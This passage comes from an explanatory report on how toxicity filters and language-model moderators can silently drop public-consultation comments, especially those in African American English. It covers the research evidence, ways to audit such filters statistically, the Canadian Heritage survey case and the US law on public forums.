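Here *q* is the proportion of the group's or theme's comments that the filter drops, and *f* is the proportion of all comments it drops (5.5% in this example). For AAE comments as a whole, *q* is 10%, so their share hardly changes. For the complaint about drivers, *q* is 50%, and its share falls from 0.60% to 0.32%. If *q* and *f* are equal, the share does not change, however many comments the organiser loses.

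If the filter had instead dropped 100 AAE comments at random, about 54 of the 60 complaints would have remained, and the theme would have had only about a 3% chance of falling below 50. The false positive rate for AAE is 10% in both cases, so an organiser can't tell from that rate alone whether a theme has disappeared. The organiser would also need to know what the dropped comments were about.

A theme is more likely to stay in the report if different kinds of people raise it. If another 40 residents had made the same complaint in other varieties of English and the filter had dropped two of their comments, 68 complaints would have remained. A theme that starts with 600 comments would also stay in the report after losing half of them, though it might rank lower. The concerns most at risk are those that a small group raises, mostly in its own words, and that only just reach the cut-off. Public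 bodies often run consultations to discover such concerns, because they can usually learn the majority's complaints in other ways.

### Opinion groups, summaries and rankings

In a Polis conversation, hundreds of people can support an idea by voting for a single statement. If an organiser adds a toxicity classifier and it rejects the only statement about drivers going past the stop, nobody can vote on that idea. The loss would be much greater than losing one comment in 10,000.

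Repetition gives some protection. If several people submit the idea in different words and the filter rejects each version with probability *q*, the chance that it rejects all *k* versions is

$$P(\text{idea lost})=q^k$$

If the classifier has a 50% chance (*q*) of removing each comment, the chance that it removes every version of a point is 50% when one person makes the point, 12.5% when three people do and about 3% when five do. These figures assume the decisions are independent. They would not be if all five people used the same flagged word, because the classifier would probably make the same mistake each time.

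Losing a statement changes the opinion groups most when no other statement shows the same disagreement, as with the split over route 14 described earlier. If people's votes on the lost statement closely match their votes on other statements, those statements will still separate the same groups. Organisers already reject many Polis statements as duplicates or unclear, so it could be hard to tell which changes to the groups a toxicity filter had caused.

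Machine summaries have no published cut-off, but they can leave out rare points too. Suppose an organiser randomly divides the 10,000 comments into 100 batches, and a language model summarises each batch and then combines the summaries. Suppose the model mentions a point only if at least two comments in the batch make it. With 60 complaints about drivers, about 12 batch summaries would mention the problem. If the filter removed 30 of those complaints, only about four would. Losing half of the complaints would therefore remove about two-thirds of the mentions, making the final summary more likely to omit the point. A real model does not follow such an exact rule, so an organiser would have to test how many comments need to make a point before the model includes it.

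Even if the theme survives, the summary may lose its most useful details. A model might still write that some passengers feel unsafe, but the filter would have removed the comment that described what a driver did and quoted the slur two men shouted.

When a comment is downweighted, fewer people see it and can support it. Grüning and Katsaros measured this effect on Nextdoor in a trial that began in November 2023. The site hid posts and comments with a Perspective score of 0.70 or more from the newsfeeds of half of 100,000 members. These members' views of such posts fell by 95%, and their averages imply that views of such comments fell by about 70%.

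Suppose 1,000 people would have seen a resident's comment and 5% of them would have voted for it, giving it 50 votes. If the filter cut its views by 70%, it would receive about 15 votes, and if the cut were 95%, two or three. An organiser who reports the 20 comments with the most votes would probably leave it out. Ranking comments by the percentage of viewers who voted for them would be fairer, because that percentage need not fall when fewer people see a comment. However, the percentage is unreliable when only a few people have seen the comment.

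A button that shows hidden comments may not help much. In an earlier Nextdoor trial, members could switch from "Filter Comments" to "All Comments" but did so in fewer than 1% of the cases where the option appeared.

### Does flagged wording go with particular opinions?

The example about drivers assumes that flagged wording and opinion are correlated. The best evidence that they are comes from American political tweets. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) randomly selected 5 million political tweets posted by a representative sample of American users. They removed tweets with high Perspective scores and measured how much the content of the remaining tweets differed from that of the full set.

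To measure this, they used a language model that turns each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Tweets with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the embeddings can be treated as a cloud of points in which distance stands for difference in meaning. The researchers then compared the cloud before and after the removal using the Bhattacharyya distance, which for two normal distributions is

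$$D=\frac{1}{8}(\mu_1-\mu_2)^T\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)+\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_1\,\det\Sigma_2}}$$

The two values of *μ* are the centres of the clouds, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how widely the points spread in each direction, and Σ is the average of the two. The first term grows as the centres move apart, and the second grows as the spreads become more different. *D* is zero if the clouds have the same centre and spread.

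At a threshold of 0.8, the filter removed 3% of the tweets. To judge whether the resulting distance was large, Habibi and colleagues sorted the tweets into 67 topics and removed whole topics at random. Removing four topics produced about the same distance but deleted 6% of the tweets. Removing as many tweets as the filter did, but at random, produced almost no distance. So the change came from which tweets the filter removed, and the filter had a greater effect per tweet than deleting random topics.

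About 96% of the distance came from the cloud becoming narrower, and only 4% from a movement of its centre. The average tweet was about the same as before, but fewer tweets were far from it in meaning. This does not mean that four topics disappeared. An organiser whose report describes the typical response might notice no difference, but one who wanted to hear unusual views would have lost some of them.

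Insults against political figures lost the largest share of tweets of any topic, followed by racism. The Black Lives Matter movement, the police, protests and prisons were also among the 20 topics that lost the most. This suggests that a filter would remove more comments from a consultation on police stops than from one on a bus timetable. Habibi and colleagues relate the finding to earlier evidence that moderation can wrongly target people who describe their own experiences of racism.

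They also explain why theme counts can fail to show a loss. If one political side wrote half of the tweets in every topic and a filter removed all of that side's tweets, each topic would still have the same share of the total. Suppose a consultation receives 600 critical comments about the bus service and 400 favourable ones. If the filter drops 10% of the critical comments and 1% of the favourable ones, the critical share falls from 60% to 57.7%. The report would still show the bus service as the main theme but might not show that the balance of comments had changed.

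The result held when the researchers used other embedding models, scores from Detoxify and OpenAI, and samples of German and Italian tweets. It was also almost identical without the tweets that contained insults. Other parts of the study are much harder to apply to a consultation:

- Habibi and colleagues measured the removal of all high-scoring tweets, including many that any organiser would reject, such as an antisemitic post. They did not separate these from false positives, and they did not examine dialect.
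- Perspective gave 10% of the political tweets a score above 0.5, compared with 0.8% of PublicInput's consultation comments scoring 50 or more out of 100. A consultation would probably lose much less.
- The tweets covered the whole of American politics. Comments about one bus route are already close together in meaning, so a comparison with 4 of 67 topics has no clear equivalent.
- The distance describes the whole collection of texts, and nobody has shown how large it must be before an analyst would report different themes.

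### Does rewording keep the content?

Removing a toxic tweet takes away both its language and its message. To separate the two, Habibi and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, to use less toxic language to rewrite every tweet that scored above 0.5. The average toxicity score fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Replacing the tweets with these versions changed the overall content less than removing them did. Rewriting helped less at high thresholds because many of those tweets contained little apart from insults.

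The researchers also adjusted the embeddings to take out the differences associated with toxic language. Removing the high-scoring tweets still changed the content, though somewhat less than before. Both tests suggest that filters remove political content that people could have expressed more politely.

The evidence that each rewritten tweet kept its meaning is weaker. Habibi and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between the embeddings of the original and rewritten tweets, where 1 would mean that the two embeddings point in the same direction. But they warn that embeddings share many general features, which makes average similarity a poor way to detect changes in content.

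Their published examples vary too. In one, the model removed the swearing from an attack on people who had voted for a politician but kept the accusation of racism. In another, it replaced a series of specific accusations against the prophet Muhammad with the vague statement that people have described him in various ways, some of them controversial. In a third, the rewritten text was less likely to trigger a filter but still contained a sarcastic antisemitic message. A resident's complaint could lose its force, as in the first example, or the fact that made it useful, as in the second. The researchers did not test whether readers would take the same meaning from the rewritten text, or how well the model rewrote AAE.

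### A model in which civil contributors fall silent

A filter might also discourage people whose comments it never touches. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) describes how this could happen in a mathematical model of a social media platform, but Bao and Liu have not tested its predictions on real users. The model assumes that the filter removes only toxic posts, so any such effect would add to the harm from false positives.

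The model divides users by opinion into a majority and a minority. Readers dislike toxic posts, but they also dislike civil posts from the other side. When the platform removes toxic posts, each remaining post competes with fewer others and reaches more readers. Wider reach encourages writers who expect a friendly response and discourages those who expect a hostile one.

Bao and Liu's assumptions imply that the average response to a civil post, with likes counted as positive and dislikes as negative, is

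$$N=\frac{2+\omega}{4}-\frac{\alpha(1-\omega)}{2}\,s$$

In this formula, *s* is the share of readers on the opposing side. The weight *α* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much readers consider a writer's side compared with the toxicity of the post. The parameter *ω* measures how much a dislike discourages a writer, and at −1 one dislike cancels out one like. Removing toxic posts leads the writer to post more often if *N* is positive and less often if it is negative.

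If *ω* is −1, *α* is 0.6 and the majority makes up 70% of users, then *s* is 0.3 and *N* is 0.07 for majority writers, so they post more. For minority writers, *s* is 0.7 and *N* is −0.17, so they post less, even though the filter treats both sides alike. With the same group sizes, both sides would post more if *α* were below about 0.36 and less if it were above about 0.83. This pattern is the same whichever side wrote the toxic posts.

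The mechanism could operate on a public ideas board where residents see one another's posts and vote them up or down. It has little relevance to a private web form, because other residents don't read the responses. AAE speakers share a language variety but may disagree about the bus route as much as anyone else, so they should not be treated as the minority in this model. The model would apply to them only if other participants reacted to the dialect itself with the hostility that Bao and Liu assume for opposing opinions.

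### Do people stop taking part after a rejection?

Someone whose comment is rejected may not write another. No study cited here followed consultation participants, but in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) examined 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022, using a classifier that scored them for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. It deleted those above a higher threshold and warned their writers.

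Comments just above and just below a threshold are almost alike, so the researchers could attribute differences in the writers' later behaviour to what Facebook had done. Among people with no recent violations, deletion led them to make about 4.6 fewer posts and comments over the next seven days, a reduction of roughly a third from the 13 or so made by similar people whose comments scored just below the threshold. Over 28 days, the estimated reduction was only 2.0 and could have been due to chance.

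On Facebook, people mostly came back, but a consultation may close before residents return, and many would have written only once or twice anyway. If the 100 AAE writers in the earlier example had each planned one more comment and a third of them gave up, the consultation would lose another 33 comments that never reached the filter. This figure is only an illustration, because the Facebook study concerned possible threats, and a resident whose harmless complaint disappears might react differently.

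In threads that had 20 comments or fewer when Facebook deleted one, the other participants also posted about seven fewer comments afterwards. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think deletion stopped arguments from getting worse, which would be a benefit. A consultation organiser would have to check whether the missing replies were abuse or useful discussion.

Hiding a comment without a warning had no clear effect on how much its writer posted later. Grüning and Katsaros suggest this is because the writer did not know the comment was hidden. Filtering comments silently may therefore keep people in a consultation while discarding what they write. A resident who is told their comment was rejected might leave, but can also object or reword it.

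Two other findings concern how people respond to treatment they may consider unfair. *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (2015) compared users whose first five posts were of similar quality. Those who had at least four of the five deleted wrote worse posts afterwards than those who had lost one or none. But the comparison included only people who wrote at least ten posts, so it left out anyone who gave up early. Bao and Liu also cite research on Reddit's ban of several toxic communities in 2020. Most of the affected users, especially the less toxic ones, posted less or stopped after the ban, though losing an entire community is a much larger disruption than losing one comment.

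The Nextdoor trials found no sign that a filter, by making people feel safer writing, brings in more comments than it loses. In the later trial, members who saw almost no high-scoring posts visited the site, wrote and reacted about as much over 60 days as members who saw everything. Each trial was large enough to detect very small effects. However, offensive posts were already rare on Nextdoor, and the trials included only people already using the site, not those who had left because of abuse or had never joined.

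## How can silent exclusion be detected?

An organiser who holds every submitted comment can detect silent exclusion by matching the comments received with those analysed. To learn whether the filter treats AAE speakers worse, people must also judge a random sample of the comments it removed and those it kept. Participants and journalists have much less information. They can look for a missing comment, compare published figures or request internal records, which is how a Canadian government survey was found to have screened out its critics.

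### Matching comments received with comments analysed

The organiser numbers each submission on arrival and checks which numbers reach each later step. In this invented consultation, the published report gives a total of 1,931 comments.

| Step | Comments left | Lost since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to submit | 2,060 | |
| Accepted by the form | 2,000 | 60 that the word list blocked |
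| Approved for analysis | 1,940 | 45 that a moderator rejected and 15 still in the queue at closing |
| Given a theme by the language model | 1,931 | 9 that produced an error or an empty answer |

The total is 129 short of the number of attempts, and a person decided on only 45 of those 129. Some of the 60 blocked attempts probably came from people who reworded their comment and tried again, so the organiser should link attempts from the same session before counting them as lost. Comparing totals alone can miss lost comments, because the totals still agree if the software drops nine comments and imports nine others twice.

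Language-model services sometimes refuse harmless material. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), researchers sent 17,495 tweets in AAE to a Google model for translation. Its safety filter blocked 10 of them, and one more came back empty. That is about one in 1,600, so few that an organiser would miss them without counting the answers.

### What belongs in an exclusion log

Matching shows that a comment is missing. To find out why, the organiser needs an exclusion log that records every action a filter takes.

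| Entry | Example for the bus comment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number and original text | 1187, "The 14 be late every morning…" | Lets someone judge the comment again |
| Times of submission and of each action | Held 4 May, accepted 9 May | Shows delays and comments still waiting at closing |
| Filter, version and settings | Classifier release and threshold of 0.6, or the full prompt | Lets someone repeat the decision |
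| Score or matched rule | 0.62 | Separates near misses from clear cases |
| Action | Held for review | Records which of the five outcomes occurred |
| Final decision, reviewer and reason | Accepted, moderator B, no rule broken | Separates the software's errors from the moderator's |
| Notice to the author | None | Shows whether the exclusion was silent |

The organiser should also store the scores of comments that passed, because without them nobody can work out which comments a different threshold would have removed. Polis's export includes part of this list, but not the reason a comment was rejected.

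Blocked attempts are harder to log, because someone who sees an error message and closes the page may not expect the organiser to keep the text. The organiser could state on the form that it keeps refused text for checking, or it could store only the time and the word that triggered the refusal. The second option protects the writer's privacy, but reviewers then cannot tell an insult from a reclaimed slur.

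### Why reviewing removed comments is not enough

An organiser who reviews only the removed comments, because there are few of them, can find what share of removals were mistakes. That share can be the same for two groups even when the filter treats them very differently.

| | AAE | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 20 | 60 |
| Removed but acceptable | 10 | 30 |
| Share of removals that were mistakes | 50% | 50% |
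| Kept and acceptable | 90 | 1,470 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 1,500 (2%) |

The filter was five times as likely to remove an acceptable comment if it was in AAE. Staff who read only the 80 removed comments might miss this, because half of each group's removed comments were acceptable. The false positive rate is the share of all acceptable comments that the filter removed, and most acceptable comments were among those it kept.

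The organiser therefore draws random samples of both removed and kept comments, mixes them, and gives them to reviewers without the filter's score or decision, because reviewers who know that software flagged a comment may look harder for a reason to agree. Each comment needs at least two reviewers who know the consultation's rules, and comments in AAE need reviewers who read the dialect well. Where reviewers disagree, the organiser can calculate the rate twice, counting the disputed comments first as acceptable and then as abusive.

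If reviewers read a larger share of the removed comments than of the kept ones, the organiser has to correct for that:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{R\,r}{R\,r+K\,k}$$

*R* and *K* are the numbers of comments removed and kept, and *r* and *k* are the shares of each sample that reviewers found acceptable. Suppose the filter removed 30 AAE comments and kept 400. Reviewers read all 30 removed comments and find 20 acceptable, then read 100 of the kept comments and find 95 acceptable. At that rate, an estimated 380 of the 400 kept comments are acceptable. Adding the 20 removed comments gives 400 acceptable comments in total, so the false positive rate is 20 out of 400, or 5%. Without scaling up the sample of kept comments, the rate would appear to be 20 out of 115, or 17%.

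A second classifier can't replace human reviewers, because it may share the first one's errors. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review of Perspective research describes how researchers trained classifiers on Perspective's scores and then used Perspective to grade them, so shared errors counted as successes. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data released by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective. If both tools flag a comment in African American English, they may have learned the same mistake.

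### How certain is the measured rate?

A rate from a small sample needs a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The Wilson interval works well for low rates:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, *n* is the number of acceptable comments and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the report's first invented consultation, the filter flagged 13 of 100 acceptable AAE comments and 32 of 800 other acceptable comments. The intervals are 7.8% to 21.0% for AAE and 2.8% to 5.6% for the rest. They don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the AAE rate is still quite uncertain.

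Finding no errors in a small sample is also weak evidence that the error rate is low. If a filter flagged none of 60 acceptable comments in African American English (AAE), the 95% confidence interval for its rate of wrongly flagging such comments would still extend to about 6%.

The formula assumes that comments are independent, which is false if one resident writes 20 of them. Samples weighted like the one above also need a different calculation. A bootstrap can handle both problems. The organiser repeatedly draws new samples from the data, keeping each participant's comments together, and measures how much the weighted rate varies. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) used a similar method on 100 interview excerpts in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, resampling whole excerpts 10,000 times because judgements about the same excerpt are related.

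### How many comments does an audit need?

The number of acceptable comments needed in each group to distinguish two false positive rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, is

$$n=\frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that does not exist to 5%. The value 0.842 gives the audit an 80% chance of finding one that does.

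| Rate in AAE | Rate in other comments | Acceptable comments needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 435 |
| 5% | 2.5% | about 905 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |

The AAE rate is twice the other rate in every row, yet the number of comments needed rises more than tenfold. The last row is probably closest to real consultations, since fewer than 1% of the comments in PublicInput's test scored 50 or more. A larger comparison group somewhat reduces the number of AAE comments needed. If one acceptable comment in ten is in AAE, an audit could distinguish a rate of 2% from 1% with about 1,130 AAE comments. But the consultation would then need about 11,300 acceptable comments in total, and few local consultations receive close to that many.

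One solution is to pool several consultations that used the same filter version, threshold and rules. The organiser should compare the groups within each consultation before combining the results. Suppose a filter flags 10% of acceptable comments about police stops and 1% of those about buses, regardless of dialect. If a consultation on police stops has 300 acceptable comments in AAE and 300 others, and one on buses has 100 and 900, adding them up gives false positive rates of 7.8% for AAE and 3.3% for the rest. AAE speakers did lose a larger share of their comments, but only because a larger share were about police stops, so making the filter less sensitive to dialect would not reduce the gap.

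### Running the analysis again

The organiser can find out whether the filter changed the result by restoring every removed comment that reviewers found acceptable and repeating the aggregation. This requires reviewing all the removed comments, because checking only a sample would miss some of the acceptable ones. In the earlier example about drivers passing people at the stop, restoring the 30 removed complaints would bring the theme back to 60 comments, enough for the report to include it.

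A language model may summarise the same comments differently each time. The organiser should therefore produce several summaries with the restored comments and several without, and look for points that appear often in one set and rarely in the other.

Restoring removed comments can't recover the votes and replies they might have received. A Polis statement that the organiser rejected immediately has no votes from other participants, so restoring it would barely change the opinion groups. The loss may therefore have mattered even if the repeated analysis gives the same result.

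### Paired tests

A paired test compares how a filter treats the same message in two dialects. It needs fewer texts than comparing error rates between groups, and it avoids two assumptions behind that comparison. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit of commercial services by Hartmann and colleagues, points out that the group comparison assumes that the labels are right and that each group's texts are equally hard to judge. If one group's comments include more borderline cases, its error rate will be higher even under a fair filter.

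The bus comment gives this pair:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| AAE | The 14 be late every morning. My mother 71 and she can't stand out there no forty minutes. Don't cut it, fix it. |
| Standard English | The 14 is late every morning. My mother is 71 and she can't stand out there for forty minutes. Don't cut it, fix it. |

The test then runs as follows.

1. An AAE speaker writes the standard English version of a real, acceptable comment, keeping its meaning, tone and any swear words.
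2. A second AAE speaker checks that the original sounds natural and that both versions say the same thing.
3. The organiser submits both versions to the filter on the same day with the same settings. A language-model moderator may give different answers to the same text, so it should receive each version several times.
4. The organiser records both scores. If the AAE version scores 0.62 and the other 0.41, a threshold of 0.6 holds only the first.
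5. The organiser repeats this with many pairs and counts those in which the filter flagged only one version.

Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the filter flags both versions of 10, only the AAE version of 12 and only the standard version of 2. The 14 pairs with different outcomes matter most. If dialect made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would be

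$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{14}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{14}\approx 0.013$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The filter flagged 11% of the AAE versions and 6% of the others. If those rates came from two unrelated groups of 200 comments each, the corresponding probability would be about 0.07, too high to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. Pairing helps because differences in subject and tone no longer obscure the effect of dialect.

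An organiser should also compare the average scores, since a filter might rate every AAE version as slightly more toxic without any of them crossing the threshold. A paired test can't estimate how many residents' comments the filter removed, because the organiser chose the texts.

Hartmann and colleagues used the same method to compare the names of minority and majority groups, using 34 pairs of terms. Outsiders can use it too, because it requires only the texts sent to a service and the scores it returns.

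### Machine-made AAE understates the effect

Writing pairs by hand takes time, so many researchers have used rules or language models to turn standard English into AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* warns that tests with such text underestimate the effects of real AAE, and De Timmerman and colleagues call such text a useful but problematic substitute. Neither paper tested this directly, and both rely on earlier work, mainly *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024).

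Lin and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions about logic, mathematics, programming and planning. On average, language models answered 59.7% of the standard English questions correctly and 52.9% of the rewritten ones. The researchers then used rules to insert AAE grammar into the standard English questions. Scores generally fell further as they added more features, but even the heaviest use of the rules lowered scores notably less than the human rewrites did.

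This is partly because AAE differs from standard English in ways that linguists' grammatical rules don't cover. In one rewritten question, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up", a change no grammatical rule would produce. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) reports a similar limit for Korean dialects, where applying every available rule still produced text with less dialect than real speech because the list of rules was too short.

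These experiments did not involve toxicity filters. Rules that change only grammar would probably understate the effect of dialect on a filter, since filters respond strongly to particular words. Rewriting comments with a language model might overstate it by adding slang or swearing. According to *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that models writing AAE often make grammatical mistakes and reinforce stereotypes. If an organiser finds no difference with machine-made pairs, that is only weak evidence that the filter treats dialect speakers equally.

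The best test texts are real comments from earlier consultations, paired with standard English versions written by AAE speakers. If none are available, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides 17,479 pairs, made by using a language model to translate real tweets into standard English and then back into AAE. Three native speakers judged whether the meaning matched in a sample of 2,000 pairs, and all three agreed on 91.3% of them. The tweets come from the collection used to build the Blodgett dialect model and contain swearing and slurs, so they only loosely resemble consultation comments.

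Translating the standard version back into AAE helps check whether a change of meaning explains a filter's behaviour. That explanation is less likely if the filter treats both AAE versions alike but the standard version differently. The researchers applied this check to sentiment, using tweets whose back-translation the native speakers had found natural. When a model gave both AAE versions the same label, it gave the standard version a different one in 13% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. An organiser who uses software to count favourable and critical comments should therefore run paired tests on that step too.

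If machine translation is the only option, a native speaker should read every translation. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) describes a native speaker who checked whether all 546 translated passages kept their meaning, read naturally and contained no added or stereotyped content. An organiser who needs 200 pairs can manage the same check.

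Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard questions until the text was as unpredictable to the models as AAE, and the larger models still did worse on AAE. An organiser could use the same control, including a version with typing errors in each test to see whether the filter penalises AAE in particular or any unfamiliar spelling.

### Whose comments are in AAE?

Paired tests need no information about participants, but calculating a false positive rate by group requires knowing which group each participant belongs to. The organiser can ask participants, have trained readers decide, or use software.

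A voluntary question at the end of the form is the most respectful method, because residents know what they are disclosing. It should ask about language, since race is a poor substitute. Some AAE speakers will skip it, perhaps because they distrust the organiser, and others will report speaking AAE but write their comment in standard English. The answers are sensitive, so the organiser should store them apart from names and avoid publishing figures for very small groups.

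Trained readers can look for dialect in a text without knowing who wrote it, but they will miss many comments by dialect speakers. De Timmerman and colleagues had a linguist mark five grammatical features of AAE, including habitual *be* and the omission of *is*, in 100 interview excerpts. All the interviews were with AAE speakers, yet 37 excerpts contained none of the five features. Each excerpt covered five turns of conversation, and written comments are often shorter. A reader who also considered vocabulary and phrasing would recognise more. The study had only one annotator, so it can't show how often two readers would agree.

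De Timmerman and colleagues gave the same task to small Google and OpenAI models from 2025. The best setup found 98% of the features, and 85% of its detections were correct, compared with 49% for the worst. A smaller share of detections would be correct where AAE is rarer. If 20% of the excerpts contained a feature, the best setup would have wrongly reported it in about 4% of the others. At that error rate, only 41% of its detections would be correct in a consultation where 3% of comments contained the feature.

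Mistakes like these make bias look smaller. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of acceptable AAE comments and 4% of others, but only 41% of the comments labelled AAE are in AAE. The measured rate for comments labelled AAE would be about 6.5%, and the measured gap would be 2.5 percentage points instead of 6. Software that identifies AAE partly by swear words, as the Blodgett model may, could instead exaggerate the gap.

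Inference also assigns people to a group without asking them, and others may read the label as a guess about race. An organiser who uses it should apply it only to a copy of the comments made for the audit, and delete the labels afterwards. For a small consultation, a voluntary question combined with paired tests intrudes less on privacy and probably gives more reliable results.

### When the filter changes between audits

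Suppose an organiser finds a 9-point gap in false positive rates in May, changes the rules given to moderators, and finds a 4-point gap in September. The change may have worked, or residents may have written about different topics in September. If the supplier retrained the classifier during the summer without telling the organiser, the organiser can't tell which explanation is right.

This happened with Perspective. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, reported the rescoring mentioned earlier, in which thousands of test prompts stopped counting as toxic. They also rescored the output of 37 language models in a public toxicity ranking, and one model moved up 12 places although its output had not changed. Another system's measured toxicity had dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% within months, and they found no announcement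 explaining the change.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude in their review that Perspective's bias against AAE is "measurable but not explicable". Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training comments, so outsiders can't establish whether the bias came from the labellers, their instructions or the texts they saw. They also can't repeat an old measurement, because Perspective has no fixed version. The problem will outlast Perspective, since OpenAI's moderation service offers only a "latest" model name, and the company can change the model without changing the name. Only one of the five services in *Lost in Moderation* disclosed its model version.

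Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to record the date of every score and to keep a control set of texts that they rescore regularly. An organiser could use its 200 pairs as the control set and rescore them every week while the consultation is open. If the scores vary more than usual, the filter has changed, and the organiser should rescore the comments received so far. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, gives better protection because the organiser decides when to update it, but the organiser still has to save each version of the prompt.

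Once Perspective closes in December, nobody will be able to get new scores from it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets as a fixed point of comparison, but these can't show how Perspective scored a particular town's comments. An organiser who used Perspective this year and wants to audit it has less than three months left to run paired tests.

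### What participants and outsiders can check

A participant can save a copy of their comment with the time of submission, then look for it while logged out or from another device. This shows whether the site has hidden the comment from others. The check doesn't work for private forms or for Polis, which shows different statements to different people, and it can't show whether the comment was left out when the responses were aggregated.

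Published totals can reveal comments that were dropped between the consultation page and the report. If the page shows 1,940 comments and the report counts 1,931, a reader can ask what happened to the other nine. Readers can also compare how many people answered each question, because a sudden drop may mean that the survey routed some respondents away from that question. Differences can have innocent causes, such as duplicates, so they are a reason to ask but don't prove that anyone was wrongly excluded.

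Polis's open data exports include both accepted and rejected statements, so an outsider can carry out a blind review like the organiser's and estimate false positive rates. They could also score the statements with a toxicity classifier and check whether higher-scoring ones were rejected more often. Most platforms publish only the comments that passed, and outsiders can't tell from those alone how many acceptable comments the filter removed.

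The remaining option is to request internal records. A useful request covers the number of comments each rule removed, the thresholds and prompts, any changes during the consultation, the exclusion log and staff emails about moderation. Such records have exposed a misleading report as well as a filtered survey. In *The Canadian Heritage Credibility Gap on Online Harms, Part One*, Geist (2023), a Canadian law professor, compared released documents with the government's summary of its 2021 consultation on harmful online content. Geist concluded that the summary had not disclosed 90% opposition to the proposal.

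### The Canadian Heritage survey

In March 2022, Canadian Heritage invited anyone interested to fill out an online questionnaire about combatting hate (Government of Canada, *Federal government launches national consultations for Canada’s first ever National Action Plan*, 2022). The original deadline was 30 April, but *Be Part of the National Action Plan on Combatting Hate* (Government of Canada) gives a later closing date of 8 May.

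Geist reports in *The Canadian Heritage Online Harms Credibility Gap, Part Two* that within days of the launch, officials noticed responses that criticised the plan and remarked that critics were not the survey's target. They added a question asking whether combatting hate should be a priority for the federal government. Anyone who answered no, a group one email called "non-allies", went straight to the end of the survey without seeing the questions about specific policies.

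The survey did not define "hate", and officials acknowledged in another email that some people might have answered no for that reason. The question therefore also excluded people who may have supported the policies. A department may reasonably survey only the communities a policy is meant to help, but this department had invited the public to respond.

The emails became public through a request under Canada's Access to Information Act, and the *National Post* reported them first. According to Freezenet's *ATIP*, one of the newspaper's journalists filed the request. Geist reproduces extracts from the released file (A-2022-00029).

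The survey excluded people for their answer to one question, which officials had chosen deliberately. No toxicity filter or other software scored anyone's language, and the case provides no evidence about AAE. But the exclusion was as hard to see from outside as a filter's would be. Someone who answered no would have seen a short survey end normally, with no reason to suspect that others were getting more questions. A person who had saved the questionnaire at launch and compared it with a later copy could have found the added question, but its purpose appeared only in the emails.

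A records request about an automatic filter might produce much less. Officials discussed the Canadian question because they had to write it and decide where it would lead. A classifier can remove comments at its default threshold without any such discussion, so there may be no record to release unless the organiser has kept a log.

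## What does the law require when a public body filters comments?

A public body that filters comments faces three legal questions: whether it may hide a comment from other people, whether it must still consider a hidden comment, and whether it must check its software for bias. American courts have dealt mainly with hiding comments, and have ruled against three public bodies over their word filters. American rulemaking law and English consultation law require some bodies to consider the comments they receive, with no general exception for rude wording. An English court has held that a police force should have looked into whether its facial recognition software was biased, and the same duty probably covers text filters.

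No reported judgment appears to concern a toxicity classifier in a consultation, or a filter that treats one dialect worse than another, so any account of how existing law applies to either is an inference.

### When is a comment space a public forum?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts governments, not private people or companies, so a court first asks whether the government hid the comment. This is usually obvious on a city's own website and less clear on an official's personal page. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered the Facebook page of James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan. Freed used the page for both his family life and his job, and sometimes asked residents for feedback on it. He deleted a resident's critical comments about the city's pandemic response and later blocked him. The Court held that this was government action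 only if Freed had actual authority to speak for the city on the matter and claimed to be using that authority in the relevant posts. It sent the case back to a lower court to apply that test.

A transport authority's own consultation page would easily meet the test. A councillor who uses a personal page to ask for opinions on route 14 might not meet it, and in that case could delete any reply without breaching the First Amendment.

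If the page is official, the legal limits on filtering depend on what kind of forum it is. A government creates a designated public forum when it deliberately opens a space for general public expression. Rules about the content of comments there must pass strict scrutiny, which few rules survive, and rules that favour one viewpoint are forbidden. In a limited public forum, which the government opens only for certain subjects or groups, rules must be neutral between viewpoints but otherwise need only be reasonable given the purpose of the space.

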